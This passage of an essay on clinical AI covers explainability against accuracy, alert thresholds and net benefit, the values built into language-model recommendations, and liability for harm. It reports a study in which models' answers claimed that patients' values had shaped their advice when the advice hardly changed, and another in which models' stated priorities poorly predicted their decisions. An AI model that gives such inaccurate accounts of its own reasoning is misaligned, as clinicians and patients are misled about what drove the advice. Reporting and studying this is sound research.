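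Even an approximation that makes the same predictions can give the wrong reasons. Suppose a model relies on kidney function and blood pressure. Both tend to worsen with age, so a second model could reproduce most of the predictions from age alone. A doctor would then read that the patient is at high risk because she is 82, although the original model never used her age. Heatmaps can fail in a different way, as in one of Rudin's examples, where the map explaining why a picture might show a husky looks essentially the same as the map explaining why it might show a flute.

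Her claim that explanations "must be wrong" is too strong for some methods. Exact SHAP values are incomplete rather than false, because they leave out how the inputs combine. Peixoto Chagas et al. (2026) note in *Reliable XAI Explanations in Sudden Cardiac Death Prediction for Chagas Cardiomyopathy* that developers can extract XGBoost's trees and write them as logical formulas. In principle, software can then find a set of inputs that guarantees a given prediction. But the full set of formulas may be far too long to read, so clinicians still have to choose between a complete explanation and a short one.

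### What two missed cases buy

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients on a hospital's wards will deteriorate, and the hospital allows 100 alerts. An opaque model catches 62 of those patients, with 38 false alarms, while an interpretable model catches 60, with 40 false alarms.

For clinicians, the interpretable model is worth having if they act on its correct alerts more often. If they act on 90% of the opaque model's correct alerts, they help about 56 patients. To help as many with the interpretable model, they would have to act on 93% of its correct alerts. That is a small increase, but most experiments on explanations used post-hoc methods, so they don't show that an interpretable model would achieve it. In the AMA's 2026 survey, 88% of physicians said validation of safety and efficacy was important for adopting AI, so many might prefer whichever model had better trial evidence.

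Managers would gain a model that their own analysts can inspect and correct, and they might not lose any predictive performance. With only 100 deteriorations, chance could easily change which model performs better, and moving to a different hospital could affect performance by more than the two-point gap between them.

A regulator has to think about scale, since two missed cases per 1,000 patients become 2,000 per million. In exchange for those missed cases, inspectors could check the explainable model for errors like the asthma pattern before any hospital uses it. One such error might harm more than 2,000 people, but a regulator can't know in advance whether the opaque model contains one.

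Payers can put a price on the difference. If the two missed cases each add £8,000 in treatment and the patients together lose half a QALY, valued at £25,000 per QALY, the loss is £28,500 per 1,000 patients. A payer should then be willing to spend up to £28.50 more per patient on the opaque model, if nothing else differs.

The net difference of two also doesn't show which patients each model finds. If both find the same 55, the opaque model alone finds seven more and the interpretable model alone finds another five. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* suggests showing users the results of a simpler model alongside those of a complex one. Staff could look more closely when the two disagree, though they would have more to read.

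### What patients and the public choose

That suggestion comes from a study of two citizens' juries, which met for five days each in Manchester and Coventry in 2019. The 36 jurors heard from experts and chose among three systems. One was less accurate than human experts but fully explained its decisions, one was as accurate as the experts and gave a partial explanation, and one was more accurate than the experts but explained nothing. Most jurors chose the most accurate system for diagnosing strokes (86%) and for matching donated kidneys to patients (92%). One juror reasoned, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". Only 22% chose the most accurate system for a criminal justice decision.

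*Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which patients chose between an AI with "a high degree of accuracy" and a comprehensible decision path, and one with "a higher accuracy" but no such path. Of the 12,563 people in 43 countries who answered the question, 70.2% preferred the explainable AI, seemingly the opposite of the jurors' choice. But patients could easily conclude from the wording that the explainable system was accurate enough, whereas the jurors knew that full explanation meant doing worse than a human expert.

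Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, found that American participants rated explanations as important when asked about them alone, especially for high-stakes decisions and scarce resources. When they had to choose between explanations and accuracy, they leaned towards accuracy, and more strongly in those same situations. People may therefore want an explanation of how scarce, life-saving intensive-care beds are allocated, yet be especially willing to give it up for accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that they defined accuracy in terms of "mistakes", which may have made it more attractive. One end of their scale was also an AI that was "not at all accurate", which nobody would want even if it were fully explainable.

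In a choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several ways, and researchers infer how much each feature matters to them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, reviewed 28 such experiments covering 30 uses of AI. Effectiveness mattered most in 17 of the 30 uses. Explainability ranked first in one study and last in another. These rankings depend partly on how widely each experiment varies each feature. Accuracy will look more important in an experiment that varies it from 60% to 100% than in one that varies it from 90% to 92%.

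Patients do not always put accuracy ahead of explainability. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites a survey of dermatology patients in which explainability accounted for 26.6% of the choice and diagnostic accuracy for 20.6%. In the same survey, 41.6% said they would not rely on an AI if neither they nor the clinician could trace its decision.

People may also want assurances other than an explanation. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 US adults to choose between imaginary visits about a rash, though they didn't test explainability. People were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if its AI outperformed a specialist than if it did worse than a general practitioner. Having a clinician present added 18.4 points and FDA approval added 11.1.

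Recent polls vary just as much with the question. Handler, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Your doctor may already be using AI*, report that only one in four Americans are comfortable with their doctor using it. But according to Vaidya (2026), in *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, a Gallup survey found that over half were comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis and treatment if a clinician could review and override them. Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, reports that 72% consider it extremely or very important to be told when AI is used in their care. A hospital can disclose its use of AI without explaining the predictions, so this result is no reason to choose a less accurate model that is easier to explain. To learn how much accuracy patients would give up for a model they can understand,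 researchers would have to offer them a realistic choice, such as between a model that catches 62 deteriorations and an explainable one that catches 60.

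## Whose priorities set alerts and recommendations?

Once a hospital has chosen a model, someone has to set its alert threshold. A more accurate model makes this choice easier but doesn't remove it. A lower threshold catches more of the patients who will deteriorate but also interrupts staff more often about patients who won't. Whoever sets it has to decide how many extra interruptions are worth accepting to find one more patient.

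### The value judgement in a threshold

*Extensions to decision curve analysis* explains the idea with the example of a man considering a prostate biopsy. He would have the biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. Of 100 men at 20% risk, 20 have cancer and 80 would have a biopsy they did not need. If he finds the choice evenly balanced at that risk, he must consider one missed cancer as bad as four unnecessary biopsies. A man whose threshold is 5% considers one missed cancer as bad as 19 unnecessary biopsies.

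Net benefit uses this trade-off to score a tool:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false alerts, n is the number of patients, and p is the lowest risk at which someone would act. One false alert has a weight of p/(1 − p) relative to a true alert. When p is 0.20, the weight is 0.25, so four false alerts cancel out one true alert.

In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom will deteriorate, and can run the same model at either of two settings.

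| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 80% | 95% |
| True alerts | 80 | 60 |
| False alerts | 180 | 45 |
| Net benefit at p = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.058 |
| Net benefit at p = 0.20 | 0.035 | 0.049 |

At p = 0.05, setting A scores 0.080 − 0.180 × 0.053, or 0.071, which is as good as finding 71 of the patients without any false alerts. The better choice is setting A for someone who would act at a 5% risk and setting B for someone who would wait until 20%.

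Setting A finds 20 more patients than B but sends 135 more false alerts, or 6.75 for each extra patient found. A is the better choice for anyone who would accept more false alerts than that to find one more patient, and B for anyone who would accept fewer. The settings tie when p is about 0.13. The hospital's records can show how many errors each setting makes, but not how bad each error is.

For this reason, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest labelling the p axis on graphs of net benefit "preference". Developers can then show the result for a range of preferences and let buyers find their own. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, which is about screening for opioid misuse, uses a wide range, with p from 0.05 to 0.50. At 0.05 a missed case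 is as bad as 19 unnecessary interventions, and at 0.50 it is only as bad as one. A tool that has the highest net benefit across the whole range is an easy choice, but neither setting in the invented example does.

Explanations affect the choice because they take time to read. If staff spend 45 seconds on the explanation for every alert, setting A takes 195 minutes of reading and setting B takes 79. The extra reading under setting A comes to almost six minutes for each extra patient found. The formula allows for this time only if whoever chose p considered it. A ward that adds explanations may therefore want a higher threshold, unless the explanations help staff dismiss false alerts more quickly.

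### Who would choose which setting

No group would always choose the same setting. A nurse with ten patients at night may want setting B, because each false alert takes her away from the other nine. Her colleague on the emergency response team, whose job is to reach deteriorating patients early, may want setting A. Managers could choose A after a complaint about a missed deterioration, or B if they find staff have started to ignore alerts.

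Setting A may save a payer money if early treatment prevents stays in intensive care, but it may cost the payer money if every alert leads to tests. Regulators don't run wards, so they have more reason to ask how the developer or hospital chose a setting than to favor one. Most patients would want the hospital to notice if they got worse, though someone near the end of life might prefer an undisturbed night.

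A more sensitive alert setting isn't always more cautious. A false alert from a discharge tool may lead a doctor to send someone home too early, while a missed alert may keep a bed occupied for an extra night. Hartford HealthCare lowered its threshold for predicting discharge within 24 hours from 50% to 25%. If the predicted probabilities were accurate, the old threshold gave a false alert the same weight as a missed discharge, and the new one gave it a third of the weight.

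Hospitals can use values-based design methods to discuss such choices before launch, but software will also run without that discussion, using whatever threshold a developer entered. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a tool that predicts deterioration within 12 hours and originally had a fixed threshold of 0.72, which was not derived from data. The model's predicted risk almost never rose that high, so the tool would have sent alerts for only 621 of 160,748 stretches of patient records and missed 87% of the hospital stays in which a patient deteriorated.

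The developers replaced it with a threshold of 0.153, chosen to maximise F1, a standard score that combines sensitivity with positive predictive value. At the new threshold, about 28% of alerts were correct, and they covered 35% of the stretches that preceded a deterioration. The new threshold at least has a rationale, but F1 does not account for how much harm a missed patient suffers. Maximising it still trades missed patients against false alerts at a rate that no clinician or patient chose.

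### How many alerts staff receive

Most alerts about deterioration are false because deterioration is rare. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* tested a model on 6,929 admissions to children's intensive care. These admissions included 504 critical events in 60,251 patient-days, or about one event every 120 patient-days. Even a good model that checks every child every hour will have far more chances to raise a false alert than a correct one.

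The same problem affects simple scores that anyone can calculate, since understanding how a score is calculated doesn't reduce how often its alerts interrupt staff. Hospitals across NHS England use NEWS2, a points score based on vital signs, to watch for deterioration in adults. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* reports that NEWS2 produces many false positives, according to both published evidence and clinicians' experience.

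As a tool becomes more sensitive, it tends to produce more false alarms for each additional patient it finds. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* compared a score that raised an alarm at five points with a version that also raised one whenever a single vital sign was very abnormal. It estimated that, over ten days on a 24-bed ward of frail older patients, the extra rule would find about one more event and produce about 14 more alarms, 13 of them false. A ward that adopts the rule is treating a missed event as at least as bad as 13 false alarms. Some wards would readily accept this, since it means little more than one extra false alarm a day. The deterioration tool with the 0.72 threshold would have burdened staff much more if its developers had aimed to catch 90% of the periods before a deterioration, because it would then have sent about 12 alerts for every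 correct one.

Developers can reduce the alert burden without changing the threshold. A model that runs every hour may repeat the same warning about a patient all night. For that deterioration tool, grouping repeated alerts from a single episode cut their number roughly tenfold. The children's intensive-care study tested quiet periods of 12 or 24 hours after each alert. This seems a sensible first step, but a long quiet period could hide a second, different problem, so setting its length is another choice about which errors to accept.

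*From Sentiment to Signal* proposes that clinicians and developers agree on an alert budget before they train a model. In its example, software scores each patient in a 20-bed intensive care unit six times a day, producing 120 scores a day. If 5% of the scores trigger an alert, staff receive six alerts a day, or about 2,190 a year. If only 20% of the alerts are useful, about five of the six waste their time. If the unit will tolerate no more than two alerts a day, no more than 1.7% of scores can trigger one. If it also wants at least one in three alerts to be useful, the positive predictive value must be at least 33%.

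An alert budget makes the limit on staff time explicit. Reviews cited in the same paper report that intensive-care nurses find alarms excessive and that alarms interfere with care and reduce trust in monitoring, so there is good reason to set a budget. But it doesn't limit how many deteriorating patients the tool may miss. A unit could meet both of its targets with a model that finds half of all deteriorations or one that finds a tenth. The unit should therefore calculate how many cases the model would miss at the agreed budget and ask whether that number is acceptable, preferably with patients or relatives present. If it isn't, the unit needs a better model, more staff or a larger alert budget.

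### One case and three roles

The threshold of a risk score trades one kind of harm against another, and a hospital can look it up and change it. A treatment recommendation from a language model also involves such a trade-off, but the model's answer doesn't express it as a number.

Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, demonstrated this with GPT-4, a leading model at the time. They described a 14-year-old boy who was shorter than about 90% of boys his age, with no known medical reason. His growth hormone peaked at 8 in a test where normal is above 10 in the United States but above 7 in many other countries. Two years of daily injections might make him slightly taller or have no effect, with a small risk of side effects. The boy might think even the chance of an extra 2 cm was worth it, while his doctor or insurer might not.

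Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions—But For Whom?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-4 the same facts about a boy's case and told it to act as his doctor, his insurance company or his parents. GPT-4 recommended treatment when acting as a children's hormone specialist, but gave a scientific rationale for refusing it when acting as an insurance representative.

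Unsurprisingly, GPT-4 argued like an insurer when told to act for one. The experiment shows that the same facts can support opposite recommendations, and that a reader who sees only one of them may not know which role produced it. A company that sells a medical assistant can include such a role in instructions that doctors and patients never see. The experiment doesn't show that GPT-4 favoured insurers when nobody gave it a role.

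Yu and colleagues point out that simple formulas contain value judgements too. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting a common estimate of kidney function for whether the patient was Black. The adjustment was meant to improve accuracy, but critics argued that it could delay Black patients' eligibility for a transplant and treated race as biology. Hospitals began to challenge it in 2020, and a national task force later recommended a formula without it. Everyone in the dispute could read the formula and see the term at issue.

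Nobody can find and delete a single term in a language model. Its developers choose the text it learns from, and then people rate its answers so that further training can favour the kind they prefer. OpenAI used about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4, and their judgements affected the model's later answers.

### Priorities nobody stated

Researchers can still estimate a model's priorities from its decisions. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), Yamin, Kelly and colleagues did this for advice on whether to go to an emergency department. They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate conversation, for a recommendation. If a model recommends emergency care whenever its estimate is above 9%, it behaves as though a missed emergency were about ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit.

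Yamin and colleagues began with an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, a service for the public, which had identified only 48% of emergencies and wrongly recommended hospital for about 10% of other patients. On the same written cases, three leading models from different companies identified 94% to 100% of emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%. GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly ran ChatGPT Health, was also very good at ranking patients by urgency. They conclude that much of the service's poor result came from avoiding unnecessary hospital referrals, rather than from a lack of medical knowledge.

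When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies it identified rose by about half, without more unnecessary visits. A change in priorities alone would normally produce more false alarms, so it can't fully explain this result, as the researchers acknowledge. They couldn't reproduce the service itself because its instructions and safeguards were secret.

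Without instructions, the models weighted missed emergencies differently, and the same model's weighting could change when it had more or less time to reason. A hospital that updates its assistant could therefore change its triage policy unintentionally. Instructions helped, but some models followed them more closely than others. GPT-5.4 came close to the priorities the researchers requested, while Claude Fable 5 moved in the right direction but not as far as they asked.

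Smaller and older models may not follow such instructions at all. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four models that anyone can download to predict diabetes in 768 women. They varied the stated cost of a missed case and worded the instruction in three ways. A model should predict diabetes more readily as the cost of missed cases rises and less readily as the cost of false alarms rises. Only two of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed this test. Both used the original wording, and those two models failed when the researchers paraphrased it.

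These models did not reason before answering, so the result is weak evidence about the leading models. It matters more to a hospital that runs a small model on its own computers to keep patient data private, because a careful instruction about missed cases might not usefully change that model's advice.

Yamin and colleagues describe a safer option. The hospital decides how heavily to weigh a missed emergency and has clinicians review a modest number of local cases. It then calculates the threshold that best fits that choice and uses ordinary software to apply it to the model's probability estimates. This makes the priority visible again and can correct for estimates that are consistently too high or too low. However, it works only for questions with a few fixed answers, such as whether to send someone to hospital. Asking an assistant to plan a cancer patient's care doesn't produce a single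 probability to compare with a threshold.

### Labels for a tool's values

In 2026, a group led by Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School proposed that AI tools in health care carry a label describing their values, called Values In the Model (VIM). The University of Minnesota Consortium's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* notes that the proposal came from RAISE, a responsible AI project, and appeared in the journal NEJM AI.

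The proposal gives the example of a 60-year-old man with lower back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that earns a fee for each service recommends an MRI scan to rule out rare but serious causes. A system tuned by an insurer recommends waiting and suggests physical therapy could speed his recovery. A doctor could defend either recommendation on medical grounds. The first also earns money for the hospital and the second saves money for the insurer, but either system could leave this out of its answer.

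Part of the label would come from the developer, who would have to disclose, for instance, that it had trained the system to recommend more procedures. The rest would come from tests on a large library of cases in which values conflict. Clinicians, patients, insurers, ethicists and others would help validate the cases and give their own answers. The label might show that a tool's answers usually match those of most insurers but often differ from those of most patients. It would also separate decisions about money and resources from decisions about what is best for one patient.

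The test cases would have no single correct answer. One concerns a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia, who refuses supplements and may need a feeding tube against her will. Among the clinicians asked, 47% put more weight on her autonomy and 53% on preventing imminent harm. Fourteen language models also disagreed. A label can show a hospital whether its tool tends to favor autonomy or preventing harm in such a case, but not what this woman would want if she were well.

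Labels would also have practical problems. A hospital's own instructions can change how a model behaves, so a label for the underlying model might be wrong for the assistant that doctors use. The hospital would have to repeat the tests after configuring the assistant. Developers may also train later models on the published test cases, so someone would have to keep writing new cases. As with model cards, the labels' main readers would probably be hospital committees.

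In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) show one way to test a model's priorities. They wrote 50 cases, each with two medically reasonable options, such as keeping a psychiatric patient in hospital involuntarily or letting the patient leave. Each option favoured some values over others. Twelve language models answered every case ten times, and 25 American physicians answered each case once.

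The physicians often disagreed. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option won more than 70% of their votes. Each model was much more consistent, typically giving the same answer at least nine times out of ten in about four-fifths of the cases. From the choices, the researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to autonomy, acting in the patient's interest, avoiding harm, and fairness. The weights for eight of the 12 models fell within the range of the individual physicians' weights. The other four models gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group.

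The researchers compared one model's repeated answers with those of 25 different people, and a single physician might have been just as consistent. Consistency becomes a concern when many doctors use the same model. A patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can ask another, but if a hospital group uses one model everywhere, the second doctor may be reading the same advice. The estimated weights are also uncertain. When other physicians re-marked which values each option favoured, the order of all four values stayed the same for only two of the 12 models. A label should probably report how a tool handled particular kinds of cases instead of a precise score for autonomy.

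### How models respond to a patient's stated values

A tool's default priorities would matter less if it adapted to what each patient wanted. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested whether four language models do this. He took one cancer case and one heart case from the notes of staff who coordinate care for patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. He added to each case either one of 12 patient statements or a note that the patient had stated no preference. One statement was "Quality of life matters more than length of life", and others concerned risk, cost, natural remedies, simple treatment plans and who should decide.

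Each model recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive it was, from 1 (most conservative) to 5. For eight of the 12 statements, Basu had decided in advance whether the rating should rise or fall. A patient who wanted the safest option, for example, should get a less aggressive recommendation. The main experiment had 104 trials, one for each combination of two cases, 13 conditions and four models.

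| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average change after a statement | Changes in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 points | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 points | 6 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 points | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 points | 5 of 8 |

The average changes were between 13% and 27% of the four-point maximum. (The paper also gives a range of 3% to 7%, which doesn't match its other figures.) Yet in every trial, all four models' responses stated that the patient's values had been acknowledged. Three models' responses also always stated that those values had influenced the recommendation, as did 95% of DeepSeek-R1's. Basu concludes that such statements can reassure a doctor even when the recommendation has hardly changed.

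The figures probably make the models look less responsive than they were. The averages include four statements, such as a wish to hear all the options, that Basu did not expect to change how aggressive the treatment was. A model that starts at 2 can fall only one point, however cautious the patient is. Sometimes the advice shouldn't change, because the same treatment may be both the safest and the most effective.

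The evidence is also limited because the experiment covered only two cases, each model answered each version once, and the models rated their own recommendations. No clinician checked whether a rating of 4 described more aggressive care than a rating of 3. Newer versions have since replaced most of these models. The experiment is more useful as a design for a larger test than as a ranking of the four models.

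Basu then used the heart case to test six ways of making GPT-5.2 more responsive. Two of them raised the number of changes in the expected direction from four of eight to five. One had the model score each treatment against several criteria, and the other had it state its default priorities first. Telling the model to list the patient's values before answering slightly reduced the average change. All these differences were small enough to be due to chance, so they are not evidence that a model follows a patient's values more closely when it has to write more about them.

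### True reasons and a hidden priority

An explanation of a patient's risk can be accurate and still leave out the priority that determined whether an alert was sent. Suppose two hospitals use the same model, and it gives the same patient a 12% risk of deteriorating. The first hospital sends an alert at 10% and the second at 20%, so a nurse comes to check the patient only in the first. The SHAP chart is identical in both hospitals and correctly shows that fast breathing and low oxygen raised the risk, but it doesn't show why the hospitals chose different alert thresholds.

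For a risk score, this is easy to fix. The screen can show the threshold next to the risk, with one line explaining what it implies. A 10% threshold, for example, means the hospital treats one missed deterioration as being as bad as nine false alerts. Staff need to read this line only when they first use the tool or when the threshold changes. A nurse who thinks the ratio is wrong can then raise it with the committee that set the threshold, instead of disputing individual alerts.

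The priority is harder to find in written advice. In the back-pain example, a scan can reveal a rare tumour, but most back pain improves without a scan. A doctor could check every sentence and citation in either recommendation and find no error, because the priority lies in which of these two facts is treated as decisive. An answer that mentions both sides may still favour one. In Chandak and colleagues' study, the models' written answers mentioned an average of 86% of the relevant values, counting the two options equally, but their decisions hardly varied.

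Asking the model for its priorities doesn't solve the problem either. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked several models how bad a missed diagnosis, a false diagnosis and a decision to defer would be, then compared the answers with the models' decisions. The answers predicted between 24% and 60% of a model's decisions, depending on the model. Priorities that the researchers inferred from the decisions themselves matched 61% to 82%, though this method had an advantage because it was fitted to the same decisions. Even so, a model's stated priorities are a poor basis for trust when they fail to predict at least 40% of its decisions.

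Before launch, a hospital can test its assistant on cases with the same medical facts while varying the patient's wishes, the type of insurance or the role given in the instructions. If the advice on back pain changes with the type of insurance, the hospital has found an influence that a list of medical reasons would not have revealed. It should also keep a dated copy of the instructions, since a vendor could change them without altering the model or the patient's record.

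During an appointment, the tool could show which preference its recommendation depends on. For the 14-year-old boy, it might recommend treatment if he would accept two years of daily injections for a chance of perhaps 2 cm of extra height, and no treatment otherwise. The boy, his parents and his doctor could agree on the medical facts and still disagree with that advice.

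## Who answers for a wrong decision?

When a patient is harmed after a clinician uses a decision support tool, a court may have to decide who was at fault. Whether the tool explained its prediction can affect that decision. If the screen showed the inputs behind a wrong prediction, the patient's lawyer can argue that the clinician should have noticed the error, but a clinician who saw only a number can argue that she had no way to check it.

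Developers can gain legally from letting clinicians review the advice. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A developer could use an on-screen explanation to support the same defence.

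In *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it*, the AMA warns physicians that relying on AI without transparency from its developer will probably increase their risk of liability. Patients can lose out too because, as the review *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* points out, opacity makes it harder to establish what caused an error.

### One patient and four outcomes

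Suppose an intensive care coordinator needs a bed and is considering moving a woman recovering from pneumonia to an ordinary ward. A hypothetical tool labels her risk of deteriorating there as low or high. The label may be right or wrong, and the coordinator may follow or overrule it.

Under American malpractice law, the patient generally has to prove that the clinician owed her a duty of care, breached it and so caused her injury. A clinician breaches that duty by failing to act as a reasonably careful practitioner would have. The hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence and can also be liable for its own failures, such as poor training. Patients can sue the developer over a defective product, but American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product.

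In the EU, national law governs negligence by doctors and hospitals, while a directive governs liability for defective products. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new version of the directive, which covers products put on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the developer liable for injuries caused by a defect, even if nobody was careless. Older tools stay under the 1985 directive, which left the status of software unclear.

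| Tool and clinician | What happens | Who could be liable in the US | Who could be liable in the EU under the new directive and national law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, followed | Low risk; she moves and recovers | Nobody, as there is no injury | Nobody |
| Right, overruled | High risk; she moves anyway and dies | Clinician and hospital, if a careful colleague would have kept her | Clinician and hospital |
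| Wrong, followed | Low risk; she moves and dies | Clinician and hospital, if a careful colleague would have seen the error; possibly the developer | Clinician and hospital on similar grounds; the developer, if the tool was defective |
| Wrong, overruled | Low risk; she stays, deteriorates and gets treatment at once | Usually nobody | Usually nobody |

An explanation matters most when the tool is wrong and the coordinator follows it. Suppose the tool used an oxygen reading from midnight, and the patient has needed more oxygen since. If the screen showed the reading and its time, the family's lawyer can ask why the coordinator missed it. If the screen left out the time, the developer bears more of the responsibility. The hospital may also be at fault if it chose to update the data only once a day.

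The Alabama developer's defence would be much weaker under the new EU directive. A licence cannot exclude liability to an injured patient, and a clinician's contributing mistake does not reduce what the developer owes her. The developer can try to recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards. But the patient still has to prove a defect, and one wrong prediction isn't enough, since nobody can expect a risk score to be right every time. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely, the court must presume a defect, though the developer can rebut that presumption.

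When the coordinator overrules a correct warning, the outcome makes her look careless, but she may have had a good reason, for example that every other patient in the unit was sicker. When she overrules a wrong prediction and the patient recovers, nobody sues, so the hospital may never learn of the tool's error unless she reports it.

### How mock jurors assign blame

Courts have decided few cases of this kind, so researchers present hypothetical ones to members of the public. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer did this in an experiment with 2,000 American adults, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment and added German adults and physicians. The physicians stood in for the independent medical experts on whom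 German courts rely heavily.

In the scenario, a hospital's AI recommends either the standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. The physician accepts or rejects the advice, and the woman is harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults (1,202) | German physicians (248) | German adults (1,358) |
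|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Overruled | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Followed | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Overruled | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

Among the American adults, following the AI raised a physician's rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the patient received, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29 points whatever the AI recommended. Physicians who overruled the AI to give a nonstandard dose had the lowest rating in all three groups. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, physicians received similar ratings whether they accepted or rejected its advice.

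The differences are modest, and every average is above the midpoint of 4, so even the lowest-rated physician seemed fairly reasonable. Participants also judged a single scenario alone, without deliberating as a jury would. Tacconelli and colleagues did not vary whether the physician saw an explanation or recorded a reason, so the experiment can't show whether either would have helped in court.

Mock jurors were harsher on radiologists who missed something that AI had found. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on simulated trials by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues. Jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time when the radiologist missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged, and 78.7% of the time when the radiologist missed a lung cancer that AI had flagged. Both rates were lower when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

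Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate. This makes sense because a correct flag looks obvious in hindsight, but a juror who knows that many flags are false can more easily believe that a careful doctor dismissed a true one. In the invented example near the start, 95 of the tool's 135 flags were false. Bernstein's group also found that double-checking the AI's results could improve jurors' view of the doctor, although it takes time.

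Jurors may also blame people for errors they would rather blame on the software. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide fault in two non-medical scenarios. About a third assigned some of it to the AI system. After the researchers told them that the system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, they often shifted that share to the victim and the user, although they could also have blamed the organisation that had deployed the system.

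Together, these experiments give doctors a legal reason to agree with the tool, particularly when it recommends standard care. That could strengthen automation bias. Bernstein also worries about defensive medicine, in which doctors order extra scans mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

### The AMA's proposal and the replies

The American Medical Association wants to move some of this liability away from doctors. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the association's autumn 2026 issue brief gives distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy clinical AI. The association argues that nobody should expect doctors to shield patients from a tool's errors when companies and hospitals make many of the decisions about its design and use. Bruce (2026) adds in *AMA lays out who should be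 liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the brief targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which decide who covers whose losses.

*The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports the AMA's principle that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and to prevent or reduce the harm. For the patient with the outdated oxygen reading, the developer might answer for a screen that didn't show when the reading was taken, and the hospital for the slow data feed. The coordinator would answer for moving her when she was visibly struggling to breathe.

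In November the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. It also wants developers to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Under its proposal, hospitals, insurers and vendors would be responsible for harmful errors made by a product whose use they had required.

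The AMA's argument is good when a recommendation looks plausible but rests on incomplete laboratory results that the physician cannot verify. Such cases also undermine the FDA's reason for exempting some tools, which is that professionals can review the basis of the advice. But the intended use of decision support normally includes checking its advice. A law that protected physicians who hadn't checked would remove one reason to check, and it would benefit the AMA's own members.

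Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally agree developers should monitor how their systems perform, because the opacity of many systems makes flaws hard to identify. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes post-launch monitoring duties that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. Neither position settles who should compensate a patient harmed by a wrong decision.

Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, described a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI developers over who will control AI agents and take responsibility for them. He said that in most states, the clinicians and hospitals using a tool remain liable. In PYMNTS's *Hospitals Can't Outsource AI Accountability* (2026), the health lawyer Alaap Shah similarly advises hospitals that they can't transfer responsibility to their vendors. Some developers may still accept a share. Doctronic,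 which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has obtained malpractice insurance.

### Whether the decision was the clinician's own

A clinician can be liable for a decision that was hardly hers. Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, distinguishes three parts of responsibility. Accountability is about who deserves blame or punishment, answerability is about who can explain and justify the decision, and attributability is about whose values the decision expressed.

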